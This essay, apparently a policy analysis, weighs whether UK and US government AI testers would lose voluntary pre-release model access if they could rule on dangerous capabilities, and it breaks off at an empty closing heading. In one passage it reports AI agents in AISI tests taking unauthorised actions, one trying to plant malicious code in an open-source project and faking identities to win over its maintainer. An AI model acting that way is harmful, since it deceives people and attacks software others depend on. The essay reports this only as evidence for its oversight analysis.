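# Would government AI testers lose voluntary access to models if they judged dangerous capabilities?

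## How government testers get unreleased models, and what judging them would add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. Their staff check, for example, how well a model can break into computer networks, or how much it would help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. The models belong to the few companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

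Pre-deployment testing is the testing of a model before its developer releases it. In both countries it depends on voluntary access, which a developer may lawfully refuse. Under mandated access, the law would require the developer to open its model to testers. Both institutes act as advisers, reporting what they find and leaving every decision to others.

A government could also have its testers rule on whether a model has crossed a capability line, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the model needs different treatment, such as added safeguards or a delayed release. If those rulings were binding, the testers would be adjudicators rather than advisers. One objection is that developers share their models only because the results have no consequences, so they would soon stop sharing them with a tester that had the power to judge. The strength of this objection depends partly on what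 access testers get today and on what terms, and the public terms are vaguer than one might expect.

### Two institutes without powers of their own

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the British prime minister and technology secretary announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. That November, during an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

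The UK government's founding statement for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." The government added that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions and that its evaluations were not a pass/fail test. The government expected companies to act where governments identified risks and was working on "processes" for this, but it gave the institute no way to make them act.

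Three months later, AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described the institute in similar terms, as a "secondary check" that gives developers feedback without any warranty that the feedback is accurate. That disclaimer is sensible for an adviser, but the institute could hardly keep it if it issued rulings based on its findings.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and technical standards. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the institute stayed open, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new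 mandate.

That mandate appears in the US Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Nothing in the mandate lets CAISI demand a model or hold up a release. But the secretary rewrote the mandate by announcement, so it can easily change.

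### From Bletchley to the agreements of May 2026

The British government knew from the start that its institute would depend on companies' goodwill. Leading developers had already pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

The Bletchley summit was the first attempt to make this arrangement firmer. On 2 November 2023 ten countries and the European Union met ten companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, for a session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the companies and records that participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, before and after release. It contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. Yet in its summary of the whole summit, the UK government wrote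 that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of models before release. Anyone who wants to hold a particular developer to a promise made at Bletchley has to rely on that summary.

The session text also made each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders tested models developed within its borders. This was awkward for Britain, because most of the leading developers are American. Britain dealt with this partly by working with the United States. In April 2024 the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access, as AISI announced.

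The first formal American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, followed on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the US institute to get access to the company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums were not legally binding.

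Britain wrote its own memorandums with developers in 2025, and these cover far more than testing. The first was the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, deals mostly with data centres, economic growth and AI in public services. On AISI, it provides only that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from December, has the firmest wording, with Google DeepMind giving AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It runs for 36 months, and the signatory is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind is based in London. The OpenAI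 and Google DeepMind memorandums are both expressly voluntary and not legally binding.

AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research partnership, with shared data and joint publications, that began the day the Google DeepMind memorandum appeared. Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac of Google DeepMind did not answer directly, but said that the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI and that no money changed hands. That arrangement is probably acceptable for an adviser, but it would be harder to defend if AISI were ruling on whether Google DeepMind could release a product.

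CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Microsoft also signed with the British institute that day. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST also said that the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memorandums.

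Within a week the Commerce Department had taken its own page about the three agreements off its website, without explanation, as reported in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link then led to CAISI's general site. That does not show that the testing stopped, a point also made in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, but it left the public with less information about an arrangement that was already hard to see into. (A separate voluntary review, aimed at cyber abilities, followed in June under Executive Order 14409.)

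Developers can refuse access, and apparently do. Anthropic declined to give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro could not confirm the reasons, and a British government spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with the company.

### What a tester receives

Depth of access means how much time the tester gets, which versions of the model it can test, how much internal information it receives and how much the developer's staff help. A developer might give the tester a finished product a few days before release, or spend weeks helping it look for weaknesses in the safeguards.

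Which version testers get matters because a model that is ready for release will normally refuse a harmful request. If it refuses to write an attack on a power company's network, the tester learns something about its safeguards but very little about whether it could write one. A determined attacker may find a way around the refusal. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI therefore asked for a "helpful only" version, which has not learned to refuse, as well as the version the public will get. It also wanted to be able to switch other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the tester chooses.

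AISI also wanted regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best, the developer's own test results to calibrate against, and guarantees that the developer would not log the tests. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or not.

Then there is time. AISI sorted its tests into three tiers, which it called an ideal still in progress:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks once staff have checked the results and written the report.
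- Tests with some manual work, such as devising new ways around the safeguards, take one to two weeks.
- The deepest tests take several weeks. In these, experts probe the model at length, and researchers may also measure how much it helps people with a harmful task.

Release dates often leave less time than that. AISI therefore designs its tests and drafts the outline of its report before the model arrives, and it has considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one. Results from a similar model may be good enough for advice, but they would be a weaker basis for a ruling on the product itself. AISI conceded that nobody yet knew how to define "sufficiently similar".

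Developers grant much of this. NIST wrote in May 2026 that they "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the new agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information about threats. In 2025 AISI credited Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying tools and details of their safeguards that were not public. CyberScoop reported that the testers found a way around Anthropic's safeguards so serious that the company rebuilt the whole system instead of patching it. Anthropic concluded that deeper access could help government testers find subtler flaws.

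A developer can therefore reduce testers' access in many ways without refusing it. It can send the model a week later, withhold the helpful-only version, or have its engineers answer emails slowly, and still truthfully say that the government tested the model before release.

### Who sees the findings, and what the public terms leave out

Testers normally share their findings with the developer first. The UK government's founding statement for AISI says it will also share findings, as appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and the public. AISI has no powers of its own, but it can pass findings to regulators that do. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests directly, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

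AISI publishes some of its results and holds back material that is proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. Inside the institute, staff see only what their role requires, and each company and each pre-deployment test has a code name. The government will not confirm which models AISI is testing. Asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

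The published agreements don't settle what a tester may do with a bad result. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind memorandums have no clauses on the confidentiality or use of test findings. The Google DeepMind memorandum does cover personal data and government purchasing, including a promise that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for contracts. Both memorandums leave room for separate binding agreements, but it is not public whether AISI has any with developers or what they might contain.

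Even less is public about the American agreements. NIST's announcements summarise the 2024 and 2026 agreements but do not give their clauses, and the Congressional Research Service observed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's two new partnerships at some length, including joint research, shared datasets and better methods, but also gives no terms on findings. The British notice, AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, is a few sentences long.

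So an outsider cannot tell whether AISI may publish a result over a developer's objection, or whether the Commerce Department may act against a company based on a test the company volunteered for. If developers share models because the findings carry no consequences, as the objection to judging assumes, they are relying on private clauses, or on habit and expectation, since the public documents don't guarantee this.

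### From private advice to a binding ruling

"Judging" a model can mean several different acts, which an invented case helps to separate. Suppose a developer plans to release a model named Kestrel in three weeks. With its safeguards off, Kestrel completes a simulated break-in at a company, from the first stolen password to a copy of the customer database, in six out of ten attempts. Experts had earlier set the capability threshold at five. This is an adverse finding, meaning a result the developer would rather nobody published or acted on.

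When a tester advises privately, it sends the developer a report and may also brief ministers. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead as planned. It has used some staff time and learned something useful about its product, and its customers know nothing about the findings. CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic, as described by NIST (2025), fits this pattern. Testers found security problems, and the companies fixed them and later wrote about the work themselves.

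If the tester publishes its findings, customers, rivals, journalists and legislators can all read that Kestrel succeeds six times in ten. The developer's legal position doesn't change, but it can no longer control how the results are presented. Timing also matters much more, since a report that comes out before launch day can affect the launch. AISI already publishes results of this kind. According to AISI's list of its work, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations from start to finish, and GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results are unflattering to a company that gives AISI access, but they are still measurements, and readers have to judge for themselves whether they are acceptable.

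A formal statement that Kestrel has crossed the line takes that decision away from the reader. The figure of six in ten becomes a classification. It has no legal force, but other people can attach consequences to it: a bank might refuse to buy any model over the line, or the developer might have promised in its own safety policy to hold such models back. In 2024 AISI was already working towards something like this. It wanted thresholds that "should trigger certain actions", with the results that would count as crossing them fixed in advance. It also thought the science too young to certify any model as safe. The two positions are compatible, because six successful break-ins show that Kestrel can do the job, whereas no number of failures proves that it can't. (Even successes can mislead. AISI warned that a tester who tunes the model on the same tasks it uses for scoring will overestimate the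 model's ability.)

When the tester recommends action to a body with the power to take it, the developer also has to consider what that body might do. The tester might advise that Kestrel stay unreleased until its safeguards withstand a new round of attacks. The developer may still launch on time if the other body does nothing, but it has to plan for a possible delay. In the United States, CAISI is close to a body with power, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Both belong to the same department, and CAISI's 2025 mandate includes collaborating with the bureau. AISI can advise ministers, but its founding statement identifies no body with the power to stop a release.

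A binding ruling would make it unlawful to release Kestrel in three weeks, and the developer would have to meet the conditions or appeal. It would want to see the evidence, rerun the tests and question the people who designed them. AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and it would struggle to keep them secret from a company contesting a ruling worth billions of dollars. The developer would also see that by giving AISI the helpful-only version, the extra fortnight and the engineer's tip on how to get the best out of Kestrel, it had made the test more accurate and so helped to block the launch.

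## The case that judging would cost testers their access

In 2026 a member of the House of Lords told a government minister that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. The peer said that some of these weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The peer asked for a law giving AISI the power to delay or prevent such launches in the UK, as Parallel Parliament records.

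The objection is that AISI knew about these weaknesses early only because Anthropic had given it access. If AISI's next report could stop a launch, Anthropic might not share its next model. AISI could then block dangerous models but would have no early way to identify them.

### What the AI minister argues

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave the fullest official version of this argument to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal authority to make companies hand over their models. Narayan answered that legislation mattered less than Britain being "pretty much the best place in the world" for checking models' risks before release.

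He thought the present system was working on that measure. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States got models before release because a statute required it. Britain was the only country besides the United States that got the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He said the companies cooperated because the government had built "state capacity" instead of writing rules. "What is the rationale for switching from that mechanism to an alternative mechanism?" he asked.

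Maynard complained that AISI had had too little time for some of its tests. Narayan disputed this, but he also called Britain's access a "very tenuous ability" that the country had kept "as a result of capability, not statute". He wanted ministers to judge any change by its effect on that access, though he did not rule out legislation.

Narayan had taken a similar position in February, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The MP Chi Onwurah asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. He replied that AISI's access was unmatched anywhere and that he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform" to improve that access, though he would keep the question under review. Another member, Baroness Chakrabarti, asked which British regulators could block an AI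 system from being deployed. Narayan could think of only one example, a set of data-protection rules on automated decisions. He said that in most areas regulators check compliance after release, while AISI studies models before release and helps developers reduce the risks.

By August, Britain had still not announced compulsory testing, although AISI had published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during its tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

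Narayan argues that nobody has shown a statute would produce access, and that Britain already has some access to lose. He does not predict that a statute would drive developers away. He puts the burden of proof on those who want a statute, which is reasonable for a minister who thinks his position is tenuous.

The evidence he gives for it is fairly weak, though. If few governments have tried to get unreleased models by law, few will have succeeded, whether or not the method works. (The EU has legal powers over developers, but they are new.)

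Narayan's point about Britain's unique position is more informative, especially when Britain's institute is compared with Japan's. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the Japanese institute with the British and American ones, partly because none of the three had regulatory powers. If Narayan is right about who gets unreleased models, Japan's institute doesn't get them, even though it poses no more threat to developers than Britain's does, so a lack of powers isn't enough to secure access. A lack of expertise is a plausible explanation, since Japan's institute had announced that it would not do its own research and development. But the comparison can't show whether an expert tester would keep its access once it had the power to judge.

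Narayan also answered a different question from the one the peer raised. He discussed the legal basis for access and said almost nothing about binding rulings. Parliament could write AISI into law without giving it new powers, or it could require developers to hand over their models and still leave AISI as an adviser. It could also let AISI rule on launches while access stayed voluntary, which is the combination the objection is about.

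### Who says that sharing depends on harmless findings

The stronger claim is that developers share their models because the findings can't hurt them. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, came close to saying this in September 2024, when the government was drafting an AI bill. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper by people the institute had gathered from industry, academia and civil society, recommended making AISI an independent body in law to protect its "collaborative and productive relationship with industry". It added that AISI "should not become a regulator, as this trusted position would be undermined".

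So the paper supported a statute, which Narayan is cautious about, and opposed a power to issue rulings, which he barely discussed. It based its proposal on the National Data Guardian, a statutorily independent official who issues guidance on health data, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers.

Even here the claim is about trust. The paper doesn't claim that developers would stop sending models, and it gives no example of a tester that gained powers and lost cooperation. It also recommends that AISI pass relevant information to other regulators, partly so that they can hold developers to their safety commitments. A finding can hurt a developer just as much after AISI passes it to another regulator, as the developer's lawyers would presumably notice.

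American officials have described their institute's lack of powers as an advantage, but for other reasons. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, stressed in July 2024 that it was "not a regulatory organization". In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank event, Kelly linked this to the speed of the technology and the need to be nimble. Kelly thought companies were "eager to work with us" because a serious accident would be bad for business and because the institute could draw on experts from the defence and intelligence agencies. Araujo and colleagues also thought that lacking powers had spared the early institutes bureaucracy and political trouble. These arguments do not imply that companies would stop cooperating with a regulator.

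Ball and Frazier (2026), two American writers on AI policy, come closer to the developers' point of view. *Kicking the Tires* proposed that developers voluntarily give CAISI their models two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that a model could threaten critical systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could spend federal money helping public bodies and companies strengthen their defences. Ball and Frazier warned that this agency must handle the information carefully, "lest labs conclude that cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership".

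Under their plan, a bad finding would have large consequences, but mostly for other people, who would get help and a head start. The developer could still launch. The stronger claim therefore needs more careful wording than it usually gets, because developers may not mind findings with large consequences as long as those consequences don't fall on them.

Another worry is that the government might use a power to block launches for purposes other than safety. Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue could extract concessions from it. The government might begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons and end by demanding that the company "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Loesel points to China, where regulators turned a system for registering algorithms into something close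 to licensing. This objection to the power applies whether or not testers would lose access, but it also strengthens the argument that they would, because even a developer confident that its model is safe would have reason to fear a ruling.

### When sharing pays

A small piece of algebra makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Economists speak of a participation constraint when a deal has to leave someone at least as well off as walking away. Here the developer can walk away, so the question is when sharing a model is worth more to it than refusing. Six things matter:

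- B is the value of the testing to the developer. Government testers have national security information that companies lack, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out, and they may find flaws before attackers do.
- S is the standing that the developer gains with governments, customers and the public by cooperating.
- R is the cost of refusing, such as bad publicity or a push for stricter laws.
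- c is the cost of sharing, which includes staff time, the risk of leaks and possible delay.
- L is the loss that an adverse ruling would cause.
- p1 and p0 are the chances of that ruling if the developer shares and if it refuses.

A developer that shares can expect B + S − c − p1 × L. If it refuses, it can expect −R − p0 × L, since it pays the price of refusing and may still face a ruling. Sharing is the better choice when

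B + S + R > c + (p1 − p0) × L

This is the participation condition, illustrated here with invented numbers and amounts in millions of pounds. The testing is worth 10 to the developer (B = 10), the standing is worth 5 (S = 5), sharing costs 4 (c = 4) and refusing costs nothing (R = 0). The developer puts the chance of an adverse ruling at one in ten if it shares (p1 = 0.1) and at zero if it doesn't (p0 = 0).

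| Situation | B + S + R | c + (p1 − p0) × L | Does sharing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings cost the developer nothing (L = 0) | 15 | 4 | Yes |
| An adverse ruling costs 200 (L = 200) | 15 | 24 | No |
| L = 200, but refusing costs 10 (R = 10) | 25 | 24 | Yes, narrowly |
| L = 200 and R = 0, but a ruling may come anyway (p0 = 0.05) | 15 | 14 | Yes, narrowly |

The top two rows show the case against judging. The developer, the model and the quality of the tests are the same in both, and the only change is that the tester's findings can now lead to a loss for the developer. With these numbers, the developer is better off not sharing once an adverse ruling would mean a loss of more than 110.

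In the last row, the loss from a ruling is still 200, but half of the risk of a ruling exists whether or not the developer cooperates. Only the extra risk that sharing creates counts against sharing, so a developer that expects the government to catch a dangerous model anyway has much less reason to hide it.

A developer that refused to share its model might still face a ruling. AISI regularly tests models that are already open to the public, so refusing might only postpone the result until after the launch. An accident, a whistleblower or another country's testers might also expose the problem. Sharing could even make an adverse ruling less likely, if early testing let the developer fix a flaw before anyone ruled on it. In that case p1 − p0 would be negative, and a large L would be a reason to share.

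Some findings, though, depend heavily on developers' cooperation. eWeek reported that in AISI's tests of late July 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over its maintainer. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters for cyber misuse. A tester needs the developer's help to turn those filters off, so for results like these p1 may be well above p0.

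The condition also applies to each extra piece of access. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer could also send AISI a version of the model without safeguards. This would add 3 to the developer's gains from testing and 1 to its losses, and raise the chance of an adverse ruling by four percentage points. If a ruling causes no loss, the developer sends the extra version because it gains more than it loses. If a ruling causes a loss of 100, the developer still shares the ordinary model, because its gain of 15 exceeds its expected loss of 14. But it keeps back the extra version, which would add 3 to its gains and 5 to its expected losses.

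A tester with the power to judge could therefore keep receiving every model but learn less from each one. This version of the objection is more worrying than the one in which testers lose all access at once, because the loss would be much harder to notice. Anyone who checked only whether developers had stopped sharing models would conclude that the power had done no harm.

No developer can put reliable figures on any of this, and some of the people who run these companies care about safety for its own sake. The condition can account for them, since they would place a high value on good testing, but it doesn't show how many of them there are.

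### A motive that new rules might remove

R deserves a closer look because some of the reasons for sharing may depend on there being no binding rules yet. MLex, a regulatory news service, describes developers' cooperation with the British and American testers as part of an attempt to avoid strict rules. Ball and Frazier appeal to the same motive when they tell developers that agreeing to voluntary tests is their best chance of avoiding compulsory ones. Araujo and colleagues thought government institutes had probably found it easier to negotiate access because companies feared stronger enforcement if they didn't cooperate.

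If so, developers already have a lot to lose by refusing access, so access is less voluntary than it looks. This seems at first to support those who want binding rulings, since a high R can outweigh a high L.

But the threat of regulation gives developers much less reason to cooperate once the regulation arrives. Suppose sharing its models is worth 10 to a developer because refusing would bring strict rules closer. Parliament then gives AISI the power to block launches. The developer can no longer ward off the rules by cooperating, so R falls from 10 to 0 just as L rises from 0 to 200, which puts it in the row of the table where sharing fails. This seems to be the best argument that testers would lose access if they judged capabilities, and it doesn't assume developers are unusually cynical.

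This argument is limited because governments can always threaten something worse. A developer that refused to cooperate with a mild law might expect a harsher one. Parliament could also punish refusal directly, but access would then no longer be voluntary.

### Why Britain has less to bargain with

The argument is stronger in Britain than in the United States, mainly because a developer has less to lose by refusing Britain. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the UK lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that none of the three leading developers was British "from an incorporation or training point of view". That is a little too bleak, since he had told the human rights committee in February that many of the people behind Google's Gemini models work at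 Google DeepMind in London. But DeepMind's parent company is American, and Narayan agreed with Maynard's suggestion that Britain couldn't stop the models from being released.

An American developer that refuses CAISI risks offending the government that controls its exports and may be one of its largest customers. Ball and Frazier doubted that any existing statute allows the president to demand models for vetting, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. But the government has many other ways to put pressure on an American company. A developer that refuses AISI risks only some bad press and worse relations with the government of a medium-sized market.

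A developer could also withdraw access without openly breaking with the testers. Developers grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A company that disliked a ruling on its spring model could say it was too busy to share the autumn one.

It could also go on working with CAISI, so AISI can offer only the value that its testing adds to what the Americans already provide. Narayan has some good evidence on this point. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. In terms of the participation condition, Britain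 can't do much about R, so it has spent its money on raising B.

A British ruling would presumably block a launch only in Britain, so L should be smaller there too, which favours the other side. If a developer would lose 400 from an American ruling and 30 from refusing the Americans, with everything else as in the first example, sharing with them is worthwhile, by 45 to 44. In Britain a developer loses nothing by refusing, so sharing is not worthwhile if it would lose 200 from a ruling, but is worthwhile if it would lose only 100. Britain's weakness is therefore decisive only if a British ruling would do serious damage abroad. Foreign customers and governments might take such a ruling as a warning, and AISI's reputation for good science makes that more likely.

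Britain can also lose access for reasons unrelated to AISI. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said at the July hearing that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. In the long term, Narayan proposes making Britain harder to ignore by securing enough AI chips, buying them from more suppliers and building up British companies in selected areas. He expects this to give Britain much more leverage within five years, and R would rise as a result. Ritchie and colleagues accept that Britain's position is weak but still propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

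### What would have to be true

The case against judging rests on several claims about the world, and some of them look safer than others.

This argument works only if findings do developers little harm today, because otherwise there is no harmless arrangement to protect. That is already doubtful. AISI publishes unflattering results, and the peer who wanted a power to stop launches cited AISI's findings in support. Narayan told the human rights committee that AISI often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, partly so that Ofcom can use its powers well. If developers have kept sharing their models despite all this, they can tolerate some consequences, and the remaining question is how many.

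The case also requires that developers share mainly for benefits they could easily give up. If they share because they value the testing, a large enough L will outweigh that value. If they share because they fear what governments would do otherwise, it matters whether they would still have that fear once binding rules arrived.

This argument holds only if sharing a model with testers considerably raises the risk of an adverse ruling. It likely does when a finding requires a model without safeguards or help from the developer's engineers, but is less likely to when any tester could demonstrate the dangerous capability on launch day.

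The case also depends on developers acting on that calculation. They might refuse access outright, or they might send models later and with less help, so the evidence has to be good enough to detect delays and reduced help as well as refusals. Governments have only recently started to attach consequences to AI models, but people and companies in other fields have long had to decide what to tell someone who can punish them.

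Finally, the argument requires that the law be a poor substitute for goodwill. A government that lets its testers judge can also oblige developers to hand over their models, and a large enough fine for refusing would satisfy the participation condition at almost any L. Opponents of judging would then have to show that developers give testers worse access when compelled than when they volunteer. A statute can require a company to deliver a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to require its engineers to tell testers how to get the best results from it.

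## The case for binding judgements, by the tester or by a separate body

If only the developer can act on a test result, the public's safety depends on what the developer chooses to do. AISI has written that its evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", but are not "government safety certificates". Britain has the evaluations but little power to intervene, as Anthropic's release of Fable 5 showed.

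Some critics who think this protects too little would give the tester the legal power to demand models and to delay or block their release. Others would have one body test models and another decide on their release, partly in the hope that developers would keep talking frankly to the testers.

### Giving the power to the tester

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made an early case for such powers in 2024. It thought laboratory tests were useful but incomplete, because a model's safety also depends on where and how people use it. It wanted regulation to give companies a reason to take evaluation seriously, which could include letting regulators scrutinise models and perhaps block the release of any that appeared unsafe, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*.

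The objection to judging is that it gives developers a reason to withhold their models. The institute worried instead that developers who can ignore a bad result won't take the testing seriously. Both worries could be justified, since a developer might willingly hand over a model and then do nothing about the report.

A year later the institute set the government five tests for any AI bill. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), they included who would decide what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system was safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. The institute wanted AI brought into line with industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals.

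A drug company hands over its trial data because it can't sell the drug otherwise, so the regulator doesn't need its goodwill. The comparison with AI is weaker for Britain, though. If a drug company stopped selling in Britain, it would lose sales to the National Health Service, and British patients would go without the drug. An AI developer would lose some customers too, but a dangerous model released elsewhere could still be used to attack British computers.

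The peer who asked for a power over launches in 2026 was in effect asking what early access is for. Ministers have tended to answer by citing the access itself. On 16 June 2026, a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had Mythos and Fable before their release, and that it had used them to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, 2026). On 4 June, in a debate on a bill to regulate AI, a minister had replied to peers partly by listing international projects that Britain had led, such as a scientific panel at the United Nations (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

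On another occasion a minister assured the Lords that AISI does "all the necessary tests to ensure safety" before companies roll out their products, according to Westminster Brief. AISI can't promise that, because it can't test a model that the developer withholds, and a bad result doesn't stop a product from going on sale. Supporters of binding powers could fairly reply that if ministers want to describe AISI as a gatekeeper, they should give it the power to block a release.

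Giving the power to the tester has practical advantages over giving it to a separate body. The people who found a weakness understand it best, and they could act within days, without first explaining it to a second institution. Few people can do this work, so a separate judge would either compete with AISI for staff or rely on AISI's account of the evidence. The drawback is that an official might have to sign an order against a developer's product days after asking its engineers for advice.

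### Why goodwill might make a tester too gentle

A tester that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to protect it. The developer of Kestrel, the invented model that broke into a simulated company in six attempts out of ten, might ask AISI to call the result "moderate" and to publish it a month after the launch. AISI could refuse, but the developer's next model is due in the spring, and AISI can't make the developer send it. An official might sincerely decide that several more weeks of testing later are worth a softer report now.

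This is a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch. It can happen without bribery or bad faith.

The capture argument and the case against judging both assume that developers share models only because the findings do them little harm. If so, a tester that wants to keep its access has to keep its findings harmless to developers. In the participation condition, the tester partly controls L, the loss from an adverse finding, and can lower it by leaving things out. So anyone who finds the case against judging convincing should also be more suspicious of what today's testers report. If AISI can instead be trusted to publish embarrassing results without losing access, there is less reason to think that a ruling would scare developers off.

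There is little direct evidence of capture, and AISI has published results that must have been unwelcome to its partners, which counts against it. But AISI also decides what to withhold, and the government won't confirm which models it is testing. If AISI did soften a report, an outsider would be unlikely to notice.

The problem is easier to see among private evaluators, whom developers often choose themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) claims that safety claims for AI "rely entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors that the companies select. That leaves out AISI and CAISI, but the proposed remedy is relevant to them too. An independent body would accredit and fund the evaluators, so that their income would no longer depend on pleasing the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party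 AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review, but that it remains very hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend.

A tester with the legal power to demand models would not need developers' consent to get access. It would still need the developers' engineers to explain the models, and some of its staff might hope to work for those developers.

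A tester with binding powers might also come to depend more on politicians. In November 2026 staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The story raised concerns about the centre's independence. Those concerns would be much more serious if the centre could block a company's product, because an administration that wanted to punish or favour a developer could do so by pressuring the centre.

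### What Britain has promised

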